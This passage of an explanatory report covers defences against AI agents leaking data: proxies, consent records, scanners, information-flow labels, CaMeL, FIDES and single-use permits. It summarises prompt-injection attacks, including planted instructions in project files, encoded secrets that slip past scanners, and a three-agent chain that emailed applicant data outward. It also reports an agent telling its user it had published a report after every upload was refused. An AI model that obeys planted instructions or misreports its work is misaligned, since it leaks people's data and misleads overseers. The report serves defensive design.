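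The checker found no violation of either requirement. The researchers then modelled two designs, one for web cookies and one for Bluetooth tracking in a shopping centre. The Bluetooth design is harder because a phone broadcasts its identifier before any exchange takes place, so companies put their policies in a shared repository that phones read beforehand. The checker confirmed that both designs follow PILOT's rules, so they meet the same requirements.

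The model had only one person, one piece of data, two companies and three policies, and the checks took less than ten seconds. Larger models produced too many states to explore. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture that the result also holds for larger models, because the rules treat each item separately, but they have not proved it.

The checks also left out policy expiry and consent withdrawal, which the survey record depends on. The model treated every policy as always active. The researchers chose this as the worst case because it permits the most communication, and they note that a developer can add an expiry check before each send. The model included events for requests, collections and transfers, but none for withdrawing consent.

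More importantly, the checker examined software designs, not running programs. The first requirement compares the policy attached to the data with the person's policy, so it can't show that a company obeys the policy it has attached. A company that stored Alice's plate with the correct restrictions and then ignored them would still meet the requirement.

### From a company to a host name

PILOT assigns every device to exactly one organisation, so identifying the receiving device also identifies the recipient. On the internet, one host can serve thousands of customers, and one company can use hundreds of hosts. The consent record names a company, but the proxy receives a request to an address, so the system needs a table that links addresses to companies. If that table is wrong, the proxy can make the wrong decision even when the consent record is correct. The rest of this mapping from PILOT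 to internet access is design reasoning.

Shared services are the most common problem, because anyone can receive data through their own account on the service. A record that named only "Anthropic" as the recipient would have permitted the Claude Cowork attack. The record should therefore also name the account, sometimes called a tenant, wherever the protocol lets the proxy check it.

| What identifies the account | What the proxy has to do |
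|---|---|
| A host name of its own, such as survey-group.charts.example | Compare the full host name |
| Part of the path, such as /survey-group/upload | Decrypt the request and read the path |
| An access key | Decrypt the request and supply the group's key itself |
| Nothing in the request | The proxy can't tell which account receives the data |

A separate host name is the easiest to check, if the service reserves it for one customer and the allowlist contains that exact name. Supplying the key from outside the sandbox gives stronger control, because the upload then goes to the account the group's key belongs to. But some services let one customer write into another's shared folder, so the rule may also need to cover the path.

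If a record requires a specific account and the proxy can't identify the account in use, a fail-closed proxy refuses the request. The group could then ask the service for a dedicated host or switch to a proxy that decrypts traffic. It could also write a record that accepts any account on the service, but only for data it would be willing to publish.

The owner of a host can also change, as happened in the Salesforce attack. An entry that links Charts Ltd to charts.example should have its own review date and a note of how someone confirmed the link. If nobody rechecks the link by that date, it lapses and the software refuses transfers that depend on it.

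Subcontractors are harder to control because the data they receive from Charts Ltd doesn't pass through the group's proxy. Charts Ltd might store its customers' files with a cloud company and hire another firm to answer support questions, and both may obtain the data. The group can list approved subcontractors under onward_transfer, based on its contract. If Charts Ltd adds another, someone has to notice, compare the change with the record and either approve a new version or revoke the old one. A technical check can enforce that decision only on the group's own systems.

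### The model's provider as a recipient

The company that hosts the model often receives more data than any other company. Its servers get the user's request, the parts of files the agent reads and the output of each command. It is easy to overlook as a recipient because people tend to think of the model as part of the agent.

They also get much of this repeatedly, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If the agent prints twenty patient rows and then makes thirty more tool calls, those rows go to Model Ltd about thirty more times, unless the harness trims the conversation. If consent is revoked mid-session, the harness must therefore block new data and also remove the rows from the conversation, or end the session. Otherwise the next prompt would send them again.

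The record for Model Ltd needs an enforcement point on this route too, because a proxy that filters only shell commands, like Claude Code's, doesn't handle the prompts. The group could run a separate gateway between the harness and the model, or configure the harness to check the record before it sends anything.

The host name may also not show which company runs the model. Some services offer models from several companies at one address and use the model name in the request to choose between them. A record for one of those companies should then bind the model name as well as the account, and list the intermediary service as another recipient. Otherwise, changing the model in a settings file could send patient rows to a company that the patients' form never mentioned.

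If the hospital ran a model on its own machines, no outside provider would receive the rows. Otherwise, the group can reduce what the provider receives by having the agent write a script that processes the patient file inside the sandbox and prints only totals. The model needs the column names to write the script, but it may not need any patient's answers. The record for Model Ltd could then permit only column names and summary figures, which would exclude the twenty printed rows.

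## How can the system tell what kind of data is leaving?

Suppose the record for Model Ltd permits column names and summary figures but not patient rows. To enforce this limit, the proxy has to know which of these a request contains. Software can scan the outgoing request and try to recognise its contents, or it can label the patient file when the agent opens it and carry the label to everything the agent derives from the file. Scanning is easier to add to an existing agent. Labels still work after the data has changed form, but they are hard to combine with ordinary code.

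### An endpoint policy with no rule for contents

In a November 2026 study, Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, examined a policy that checks where a request goes and ignores what it carries. Their coding agent could send reports to a service called "ingest". It could not contact a second service, "sync", or change the project's automated workflow files. Before involving an agent, the researchers ran 22 hand-written actions through the policy:

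| Type of action | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 14 | 0 |
| Prohibited | 6 | 6 |
| Blind spot | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show no errors. Both blind-spot actions were requests to ingest. One carried a line from a file of secrets, and the other named a path on the service that the policy ignored. The policy could have inspected the request's body, but it had no rule for doing so. The researchers chose and labelled the actions themselves, so they present the counts as a check on those 22 cases, not as an error rate.

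They then ran an agent on harmless tasks and on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. They ran each task twice in each of five set-ups. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either service, the agent contacted sync, or a protected file changed. They judged this from the saved files and what the services received, without relying on the controls' own logs.

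| Set-up | Harmful runs, pilot | Harmful runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, pilot and larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
| Endpoint policy | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8, 12 of 24 |
| Policy and sandbox, with approved requests sent from outside | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
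| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |

The sandbox without a network had no harmful runs, but every harmless task that needed an upload failed. In the fourth set-up, a program outside the sandbox sent any request that the policy approved. The uploads worked again, but so did the attacks that sent the secret to ingest.

The study used one small local model, attacks that did not adapt to the defences, and tasks that the researchers wrote. Two runs of the same task are also not independent. Even if all 36 runs were independent, finding no harmful ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Singh and Srinivasa therefore present their result as a counterexample to treating approval of a destination as approval of the data sent there, and make no claim about how often such leaks happen in practice.

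### Scanning at the exit

The fifth set-up uses one of the simplest scanners. At the start of a run, it lists every non-comment line of at least eight characters in the secrets file. It blocks any upload that contains one of those lines in full. This stopped the leaks in the pilot. In the larger set, it failed in both runs of one task because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. It also missed both attacks in a separate test with encoded secrets.

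Other pattern scanners look for a format, such as a hospital's patient numbers or an access key with a known prefix. Free-text comments have no fixed format, so a group might add a classifier, a model trained on examples to recognise medical information. A classifier usually gives a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the proxy refuses to send the data. Lowering the threshold lets less patient data through but causes more false alarms.

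False alarms can outnumber real detections even when the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 10 contain patient data. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, and would let one request with patient data through. If staff get used to dismissing the false alarms, they may dismiss some of the correct ones too.

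The system sometimes can't tell what kind of data is leaving from the text alone. The number 54 might be the average age in a survey or one patient's age. A scanner checking outgoing data reads the same two characters in both cases, and the difference is in how the agent's code produced them.

Scanners can also miss data that has been transformed. They compare a request with patterns or examples, but a translation, paraphrase or encoded copy can carry the same information in different characters. Decoding requests before scanning helps only with encodings that someone anticipated. Properly encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so a scanner can at best flag it as unreadable. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes a way to confine compromised coding agents, therefore treats pattern scanning only as a defence against careless or verbatim leaks.

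The same difficulty affects attempts to measure leaks. Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three encoded disclosures, which they found only by decoding the saved requests. A group that tests its scanner with a second scanner could also miss encoded leaks.

A language model can also judge outgoing requests. In a further 80 runs, the researchers used SafeAgents, a tool that scans an agent's proposed actions and passes some of them to a model. The encoded secrets never reached the judge, so SafeAgents let them through. Of the 18 requests that did reach it, the judge blocked six and failed to return a readable answer for twelve. The system failed closed and refused those twelve. When the researchers replayed them, the judge again reached its limit of 256 tokens before finishing an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it returned a block verdict for all 18 requests. The replay did not test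 how often the judge would wrongly block harmless requests.

### Labels that travel with the data

The system labels data at its source. The mathematics behind the labels dates to 1976, when Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* described security classes as a lattice, which here means a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive, with a rule for combining any two. The combined label, called their join and written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If the only labels are "public" and "secret", data that combines a public file and a secret file is labelled "secret".

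A consent record distinguishes between recipients, so it needs more than two labels. In the 1990s, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov used labels that name who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies reader labels to AI agents. Data that combines two sources may go only to people allowed to read both, so the join of their labels is the intersection of the two sets of readers.

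Suppose the hospital (A) and the research group (B) may read the patient rows. The group has also licensed a table of typical scores, which it may share with Charts Ltd (C) but not with the hospital. If the agent's script produces a file comparing each patient with the typical scores, its label is

{A, B} ⊔ {B, C} = {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

Only the group may read the new file. Charts Ltd has no permission for the patient rows, and the hospital has none for the licensed table. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is the set of people a request would reach, the proxy may send the request only if *R* ⊆ *S*. An upload to Charts Ltd fails this test even if the script has encoded or compressed the file, because those operations don't change the label.

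The result still depends on correct initial labels. Costa and colleagues, for instance, infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If a colleague left an unlabelled copy of the patient file in the project folder, the system would need a strict default label to stop the copy from leaving.

Labels can also record who may have influenced the data. The join of two of these integrity labels is the union of their possible writers, because a document assembled from two sources could contain text from any writer of either one. An agent can then refuse to send email or move money if the decision depends on text that a stranger might have written.

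### One process, one label

A system can keep a separate label on every value only if it tracks each operation in a program. That is possible in a restricted language with its own interpreter, but the survey agent writes ordinary Python and calls compiled packages, which work directly on the computer's memory. The operating system can record that a process opened the patient file and later tried to connect to charts.example, but not whether the bytes in the upload came from the file.

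After a process reads the patient file, the safe assumption is that everything it writes contains data from that file. Each output therefore gets the file's label joined with the labels of everything else the process has read. The label also has to follow the data out of the process. *AgentLoupe* (2026) does this inside the Linux kernel. A new process inherits its parent's label, a labelled process passes its label to any file it writes, and the next process to open that file receives the label too. Network messages between processes also carry it. AgentLoupe uses these labels to trace which prompt caused an action, but a label for patient data could spread the same way. According to *ContractWarden* (2026), common Linux restrictions such as AppArmor and Landlock can't automatically express a rule that reading one file restricts network access for everything derived from it.

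Singh and Srinivasa tested a crude version, an extra rule that refused all web requests and shell commands after the agent had read a named sensitive file. None of the six attack runs caused harm, compared with all six when there were no controls. But in the harmless runs, the rule also refused all ten uploads and commands that the agent tried after reading the file, including four commands that only encoded a public file.

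A language model raises the same problem as a compiled package. It processes its whole prompt together, so nobody can reliably determine which parts influenced a given sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. They also mention a looser method, from earlier work involving several of them, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those messages alone. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. A score could reduce unnecessary refusals, but someone again has to choose a threshold.

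Data can also influence a request without appearing in it. If a script uploads a chart only when the file contains a certain diagnosis, the existence of the upload reveals the answer. *SPA* (2026), a design that checks an agent's plan before running it, handles this with a label for the condition under which each step runs. For a step *s* with inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the label is

λ(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*xₙ*)

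where *pc* is the label of that condition. The upload therefore counts as patient data even if the chart itself is public. The cost is more refusals, because the checker doesn't know which branch will run and has to apply the label to both.

### Why labels keep getting stricter

Joins can add restrictions but never remove them. An agent that runs for hours will eventually read something sensitive, and almost everything it produces afterward will be labeled sensitive too. Researchers call this label creep.

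In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass results to each other. Each agent kept the strictest label it had encountered. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, and compared it across different arrangements of agents and more than 9,000 artificial tasks.

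Direct connections between agents reduced the spread of labels, because no other agent had to relay the data and pick up its label. With five working agents and a task in which four of twenty calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Using more agents also reduced the spread, but if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. The survey group could apply this by keeping the agent that reads patient rows separate from the one that installs packages.

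None of the arrangements, including the ideal one, stopped the label creep. The percentages may not carry over to working systems, because the simulation had only two labels and no language model, and a real policy might not refuse every call made under a sensitive label. Labels would still drift upward in working systems, since the drift follows from the rule for joins.

### Releasing a summary

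The survey's purpose is to publish averages computed from patient rows. The rule for joins gives an average over 380 patients the same label as the rows. Publishing the average requires an explicit step, usually called declassification, that replaces this label with a less restrictive one.

The agent can't be the one to take that step. A prompt injection could persuade it to relabel the whole file, and a malicious package could do so directly. As design reasoning, the group could give the job to a small program outside the sandbox:

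1. The agent asks for a summary from a fixed list, such as the average score for each age band.
2. The program reads the rows and calculates the summary itself.
3. It refuses any band with fewer than 20 patients, and rounds the results.
4. It labels the results "summary figures" and records the release.

The second step matters most because if the agent's code calculated the averages and the program only checked their format, the program could not verify that the numbers were averages. The minimum group size prevents an "average" of one patient. Two permitted averages can still reveal a patient's score if their groups differ only by that patient, so the program also has to account for earlier releases.

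Several 2026 systems limit who can relabel data and how far. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays until an explicit release rule applies, and a model's explanation can't remove it. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each release valid once, for one sender, one destination and one exact payload. The approval also specifies the versions of the source data and the policy, so correcting a patient's row after approval would presumably invalidate it.

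A release rule can also be a list of permitted messages. In Singh and Srinivasa's study, a rule that accepted only four exact strings blocked both encoded attacks. It also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule required a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A revised rule that ignored such formatting differences accepted both harmless uploads and still refused both attacks. The researchers wrote the revision after studying the failures and tested it in four runs with one fixed public message. The survey group's table of averages changes with the data, so the group would need a rule for the table's format as well as the trusted calculation.

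### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps finer labels by restricting the program that handles the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program for the task. This model never reads the files or web pages that the program will process. When the program has to interpret such text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. A patient's comment may therefore distort a summary, but it can't add an upload to the program.

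CaMeL runs the program in a special interpreter that tracks which values contributed to each result. It attaches what it calls capabilities to every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) represents these mathematically as a pair: the sources that influenced the value and the components that may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the capabilities of the arguments against a policy. If the survey program passed patient rows to the upload tool, the policy could block the call even though the user had asked for an upload.

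The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 attacker goals, which it plants as instructions in the data the agent reads. Singh and Srinivasa cite a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

That small loss was measured on tasks built around tools such as email and calendars. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL accepts only a subset of Python that excludes recursion and functions the agent defines. A statistics package would have to run as a separate tool. The interpreter could label the package's inputs and outputs but couldn't follow the data inside it, so the output would get a single label covering everything the package had read.

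### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for an agent that chooses its next action after each result, instead of writing the whole program first. Before a tool's output enters the conversation, FIDES compares the output's label with the conversation's. If the output is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward an email without reading it, and the conversation keeps its less restrictive label.

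FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. First, actions with consequences, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted text. Second, data may go to a channel only if everyone on that channel is allowed to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a prompt injection from triggering an action, but it would limit where the data could go.

When the agent needs information about the hidden text, FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The type becomes part of the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a policy that permits small answers should also limit their number.

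On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the planners completed these percentages of tasks when no attack was present:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The researchers counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either agent with checks. Hiding data therefore prevented most attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers examined them by hand and rejected them.

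The security measures lowered GPT-4o's average from 84% to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8% to 16%. Many of the remaining failures were correct refusals. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids for untrusted text.

The zero result may not carry over to real deployments, which have to label data without knowing where attacks will appear. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so every field used in an attack was already labelled untrusted. The evaluation also used only integrity labels to decide which data to hide, and it left out the restricted answers. FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct copying of data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

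### When agents write code or call other agents

Neither AgentDojo result tests an agent that runs arbitrary code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* covers that case with TACIT, a system in which the agent writes programs in Scala 3, a language with a strict type system. Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called Classified. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but the compiler rejects the program if that function could print, write a file or use the network. The result stays wrapped, so a program could calculate averages from patient rows without the agent ever having a readable row. The agent can still use recursion and define its own functions, which CaMeL forbids. But the survey group would have to give up its Python package, and somebody would still have to write the program that releases the averages. The paper leaves checks on that step, called declassification, to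 future work.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also builds labels into the programming language, and it loosens another of CaMeL's limits by letting a subagent that handles untrusted text use tools. Reading that text restricts which tools the subagent can call afterwards. The researchers tested this in the worst case by forcing compromised subagents to carry out the attacker's instructions.

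Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent read job applications from a database that contained a malicious instruction. The second, a coordinator, put a summary of the results into a request to the third, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, followed the planted text, and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

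The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the data keeps its labels. In their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off the policies on where data may go, so all three figures measure whether an attacker could redirect the agents. If the survey agent pasted patient rows into a request to a second agent, a consent check on the second agent's uploads would work only if the rows had kept their label.

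## How are the profile and the consent record combined into one decision?

The checks described so far can tell the proxy where a request would go, which company would receive it and what kind of data it carries. The proxy still has to turn those findings into a decision to send or refuse. The design here follows principles from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained how to control access to computers that many people share. Three of their eight design principles apply directly:

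- Fail-safe defaults: a system should grant access because a rule permits it, never because no rule forbids it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in.
- Complete mediation: the system should check every access, and should be wary of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check.
- Separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

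A data transfer goes ahead only if both the execution profile and the consent record allow it. In the survey group, the administrator maintains the profile and the study lead authorises the records, so a mistake by one of them shouldn't be enough to send patient rows to a stranger.

### The rule

As design reasoning, a request goes out only if each of these checks returns "yes":

1. The controlled route is the code's only way out of the sandbox.
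2. The execution profile permits the request.
3. A valid consent record covers the recipient and every class of data in the request.
4. A person has approved the request, if the group's policy calls for live approval.

A check can also return "no" or "unknown". For example, the profile check returns "no" if the host isn't on the allowlist, and "unknown" if it can't read the allowlist. To combine the answers, the proxy ranks them no < unknown < yes and takes the lowest. If *R*, *P*, *C* and *A* are the answers about the route, profile, consent record and approval, the decision is

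*D* = min(*R*, *P*, *C*, *A*)

and the proxy sends the request only if *D* is "yes". When policy doesn't call for approval, *A* is "yes".

Both "no" and "unknown" lead to a refusal, but keeping them separate helps whoever has to deal with it. A "no" stands until somebody changes a grant, while an "unknown" may go away once the classifier restarts. If the host isn't on the allowlist and the classifier has also timed out, *D* is "no", which is more useful because repairing the classifier wouldn't get the request through.

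The proxy can't determine *R* from the requests it receives, because requests that bypass it never reach it. The launcher, the program that starts the sandbox, has to supply *R* by confirming, before the agent's code runs, that direct connections fail.

Refusals can also help an attacker. A malicious package might try different encodings of patient rows until the classifier misses one. The proxy can make this harder by returning the same short error for every refusal, keeping the details in its log, and ending the run after a set number of refusals.

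### Matching a whole record

Software could get the third check wrong by comparing each field separately. Suppose the group has two records. One lets Model Ltd receive survey rows without comments, and the other lets Charts Ltd receive summary figures. If the software puts all the recipients in one list and all the content classes in another, it will allow all four combinations, including sending survey rows to Charts Ltd, although the group authorised only two.

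Zhu and Wang (2026) warn about the same flaw, that independent allowlists permit every combination of their entries. Their paper, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, is about agents that obtain new accounts, credentials or computers.

The proxy therefore has to find one record that fits the request in every field. If *K*(*q*) is the set of content classes in request *q*, a record *r* covers the content only if

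*K*(*q*) ⊆ classes(*r*)

and *r* must also match the sender, recipient, account, purpose and time. Adding two records together would be unsafe. One record might let Model Ltd receive patients' scores for analysis, and another might let it receive their comments for translation. A request containing both would link each comment to a patient's scores, which neither record authorised.

### One request, step by step

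The pseudocode shows how the proxy could handle each request:

```text
run       = the run that owns this connection
profile   = the profile assigned to that run
host      = the host and port in the request
recipient = the owner of that host and account
classes   = the kinds of data in the whole request
record    = one valid record matching the sender, recipient,
            account, classes and purpose

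answers = [only route out?, profile permits it?,
           record covers it?, approval present if needed?]

if any answer is not "yes":
    log the answers and refuse

address = look up the host and check the address
permit  = one-use permit for this exact request
log the permit
check that nothing recorded in the permit has changed
use up the permit and send the checked bytes to that address
log the outcome
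```

Any error, timeout or missing value, including a failure to write the permit to the log, counts as "unknown". As before, the address lookup happens only after the host name has passed.

The proxy has to decrypt the request and hold all of it until the check finishes. If it forwarded each part on arrival, it might send half of the patient rows before detecting them. The separate gateway for prompts to Model Ltd has to follow the same procedure.

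Several components supply the answers, all of them outside the sandbox:

| Step | Component | How it limits the agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the run and profile | Launcher | It gives each sandbox its own channel to the proxy, so the code can't claim to be another run |
| Identify the recipient | Proxy, with a table of host owners | Only the administrator can edit the table |
| Classify the content | Label store and classifier | The code can't edit labels, but it can word a request to mislead the classifier |
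| Find a record | Consent store | The proxy can read records but can't write them |
| Check approval | Approval service | A person answers on a screen that the agent can't operate |
| Bind and send | Proxy | The proxy holds the upload key |
| Log | Log server | It accepts new entries but no edits |

The agent must not be able to write either grant, because anyone who misled the agent could then use it to authorise their own request. The agent may still report that it needs files.example to finish the job, and the administrator could add the host or decline. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for programs that host agents, sets the same limit. A model's output may request the use of a recorded grant but can't create or widen one. Under Grida's design, a saved setting that untrusted text could have influenced doesn't count as a grant until a person confirms the exact destination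 through a trusted part of the program.

### Why neither grant may create the other

Filling in the allowlist automatically from the consent records would save the work of keeping the two in agreement, but it would let anyone who stole the study lead's password open a new host and authorise patient data to go there. For example, if the thief added a record for Charts Ltd, the software would also add charts.example to the allowlist.

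It would be just as bad for the software to create a consent record for every host the administrator allows, because that would treat a decision about software downloads as a decision about patient data.

Grida applies this principle to extensions, which are add-on programs for an agent. Installing an extension, starting it, letting it use the network and letting the agent call it each need a separate grant, and "No one grant implies another." The survey group's software could safely point out a consent record whose recipient has no permitted host, or a permitted host whose owner has no consent record, but a person would have to supply the missing grant.

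### Six requests from the survey agent

The survey profile lists packages.example, model.example and charts.example. A consent record lets Charts Ltd receive summary figures until the end of 2026. The table of host owners lists Charts Ltd as the owner of charts.example and archive.charts.example, and has no entry for files.example. The route check returns "yes" for all six requests, and none of them needs live approval.

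| Request | Profile | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary figures to charts.example | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| Patient rows to charts.example | Yes | No | Refused |
| Summary figures to archive.charts.example | No | Yes | Refused |
| Summary figures to charts.example on 2 January 2027 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Upload to charts.example when the classifier times out | Yes | Unknown | Refused |
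| Summary figures redirected from charts.example to files.example | No | Unknown | Redirected request refused |

Only the first request satisfies both the profile and the consent record. The profile alone would have allowed four of these requests, including the patient rows, and the record alone would have allowed two.

The upload to archive.charts.example is refused, even though Charts Ltd is allowed to have the figures, because the host might offer functions that the administrator hasn't reviewed, such as running programs that a customer uploads. The consent record covers only who may receive the data, not what else the agent could do there.

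In the last row, charts.example receives the summary and replies with a redirect that makes the web library try to send the whole upload again, this time to files.example. The proxy refuses this second request because files.example isn't on the allowlist and has no known owner. Grida likewise requires a new authorisation at every redirect. It also removes credentials from a request redirected to a different site, unless a separate grant covers their use there.

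### Does a package download need a consent record?

When the survey agent downloads a statistics package, its request should contain only the package's name and version. Requiring a consent record seems excessive because the request sends no personal data. The obvious solution is to exempt requests that carry no project data.

The exemption is hard to apply safely because the proxy must first establish that a request carries no project data. A malicious package could put patient rows in the URL of another download, and a classifier might miss them. If "no sensitive data found" were enough to exempt a request, the classifier's mistake would let that request skip the consent check.

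A standing record avoids the exception. The group would write it once, to let the company behind packages.example receive "package names and versions", with no data subjects and a long expiry date. To decide whether a request belongs to that class, the proxy would compare it with a fixed list of the packages and versions the project uses, and refuse anything else.

The list of allowed packages should be short, because a malicious program can leak data through the names it requests. If the proxy accepted any of 500,000 package names, each choice of name could carry about 19 bits of information (log₂ 500,000), enough to send a patient's diagnosis in a few requests. A list of eight packages, each downloaded once, can carry far less. Package names may also be revealing in themselves, for instance if a company's unreleased product depends on an unusual package. In that case, the group could keep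 its own copies of the packages and block access to packages.example.

### Changes between the check and the upload

After the proxy approves a file of summary figures, a script could replace the file with the patient table before the upload starts. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, October 2026), a design for controlling business agents, describes a similar substitution. An agent has permission to take a test machine out of service, but presents that permission with the name of a production database machine.

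The proxy can prevent this by sending the same bytes that it checked, without reading the file again. The request isn't the only thing that can change, though, so the permit has to record several things:

| What could change after the check | What could go wrong | What the permit records |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Patient rows replace the summary | A hash of the whole request |
| The host's numerical address | The upload reaches an internal system | The address that the proxy checked |
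| The host's owner | A new company receives the data | The version of the table of host owners |
| The profile or consent record | The upload relies on a permission that someone has withdrawn | The version of each grant |

Just before sending, the proxy recalculates these values and compares them with the permit. If any value differs, it discards the permit and restarts the decision.

Zhu and Wang use permits of this kind when an agent acts through a resource it has acquired. Each permit covers one action and records the recipient, the purpose, the data domain (their term for a category of data) and the version of the table that assigns each target to a data domain. A target missing from the table can't get a permit. The system repeats the checks just before the action and marks the permit as used in the same transaction that accepts the action, so a copy of the permit won't work afterwards.

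An agent may also be able to perform one action in several ways, such as clicking a button, running a command or calling an API. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) ties each permit, called a ticket, to one of these routes. If an agent gets a ticket for the button and tries to use it for a command, the system cancels the ticket and makes the agent apply again, even if the policy permits both routes. Each route needs its own ticket because the routes may behave differently. For example, a chart site's web page might keep new uploads private unless the user changes a setting, while its command-line tool publishes them immediately.

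Their tickets are also bound to a "profile", but this is a versioned inventory of the routes to each action, not a set of limits on a sandbox. Any change to the inventory invalidates all unused tickets. The survey proxy could treat its execution profile the same way, so that editing the allowlist would cancel every permit issued under the old version.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1970s glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that a system may accept as incontestable proof of authority. These newer permits give their holder less power, because even a genuine permit fails if the facts have changed.

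For the survey, a short gap remains between the consent check and the transfer, perhaps a few milliseconds. Both of Zhu and Wang's designs make the last check part of the same transaction as the action. Charts Ltd's website has no access to the group's consent records, so the proxy can only check them and then send the data. A revocation that arrives between those two steps does not stop the transfer.

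### Revocation during a transfer

A survey prompt takes a fraction of a second to send, but a larger study might upload a 600 MB file, which takes a minute at 10 MB per second. If the study lead revokes the consent record after 20 seconds, 200 MB has already been sent. A proxy that checks the record only at the start would send the other 400 MB.

The proxy could check the record again every five seconds and close the connection if the record is no longer valid. At that transfer speed, at most about 50 MB more would leave after the revocation. The consent store could notify the proxy of each revocation, which would be faster, but the proxy should still make its regular checks in case a message is lost. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built for training agents already closes old connections when its policy changes, and a revoked record could trigger the same action.

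As He and Yu note of their design, a revocation can't recall a request already in transit. The receiving service may discard an incomplete file or keep the part that arrived. The group should assume the recipient has every byte the proxy sent, log the transfer as partial, and ask the recipient to delete what it received.

### Retries after a lost response

If charts.example receives an upload but its reply gets lost, the proxy can't determine whether the upload worked. Web libraries often retry after such errors, which could publish the figures twice. Repeating a payment or an order could be expensive.

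KedgeFlow treats the permission as used once a gateway has claimed it. If no reply arrives, the gateway records the outcome as unknown. It can later query the target for the outcome without repeating the action or restoring the permission. Zhu and Wang's cross-interface system similarly reports "indeterminate" when an action may have happened but there is no valid receipt. It also gives each task and request a shared key, so the agent can't repeat a completed action by getting a new ticket through another route.

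The survey proxy could follow the same approach:

1. Keep the permit marked as used.
2. Ask charts.example whether the upload exists, in a new request with its own permit.
3. Upload again only if the answer is clearly no, after repeating the whole decision.

The proxy should create the shared key, perhaps from the recipient and a hash of the content. If the agent chose the key, it could pick a new one to make a retry look like a different upload.

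Package downloads need less care because fetching the same file twice does no harm. The proxy can automatically issue a new permit for each attempt, but it should still check the grants each time.

### Grants passed to sub-agents

An agent may give part of its job to a sub-agent. In Grida's design, the sub-agent gets only permissions that the parent is allowed to pass on and that the sub-agent has declared it needs. Suppose the survey agent may pass on access to model.example and charts.example, and the sub-agent asks for charts.example and files.example:

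{model.example, charts.example} ∩ {charts.example, files.example} = {charts.example}

By default, Grida doesn't let an agent pass on credentials or permission to contact a destination, so someone has to mark charts.example as transferable first.

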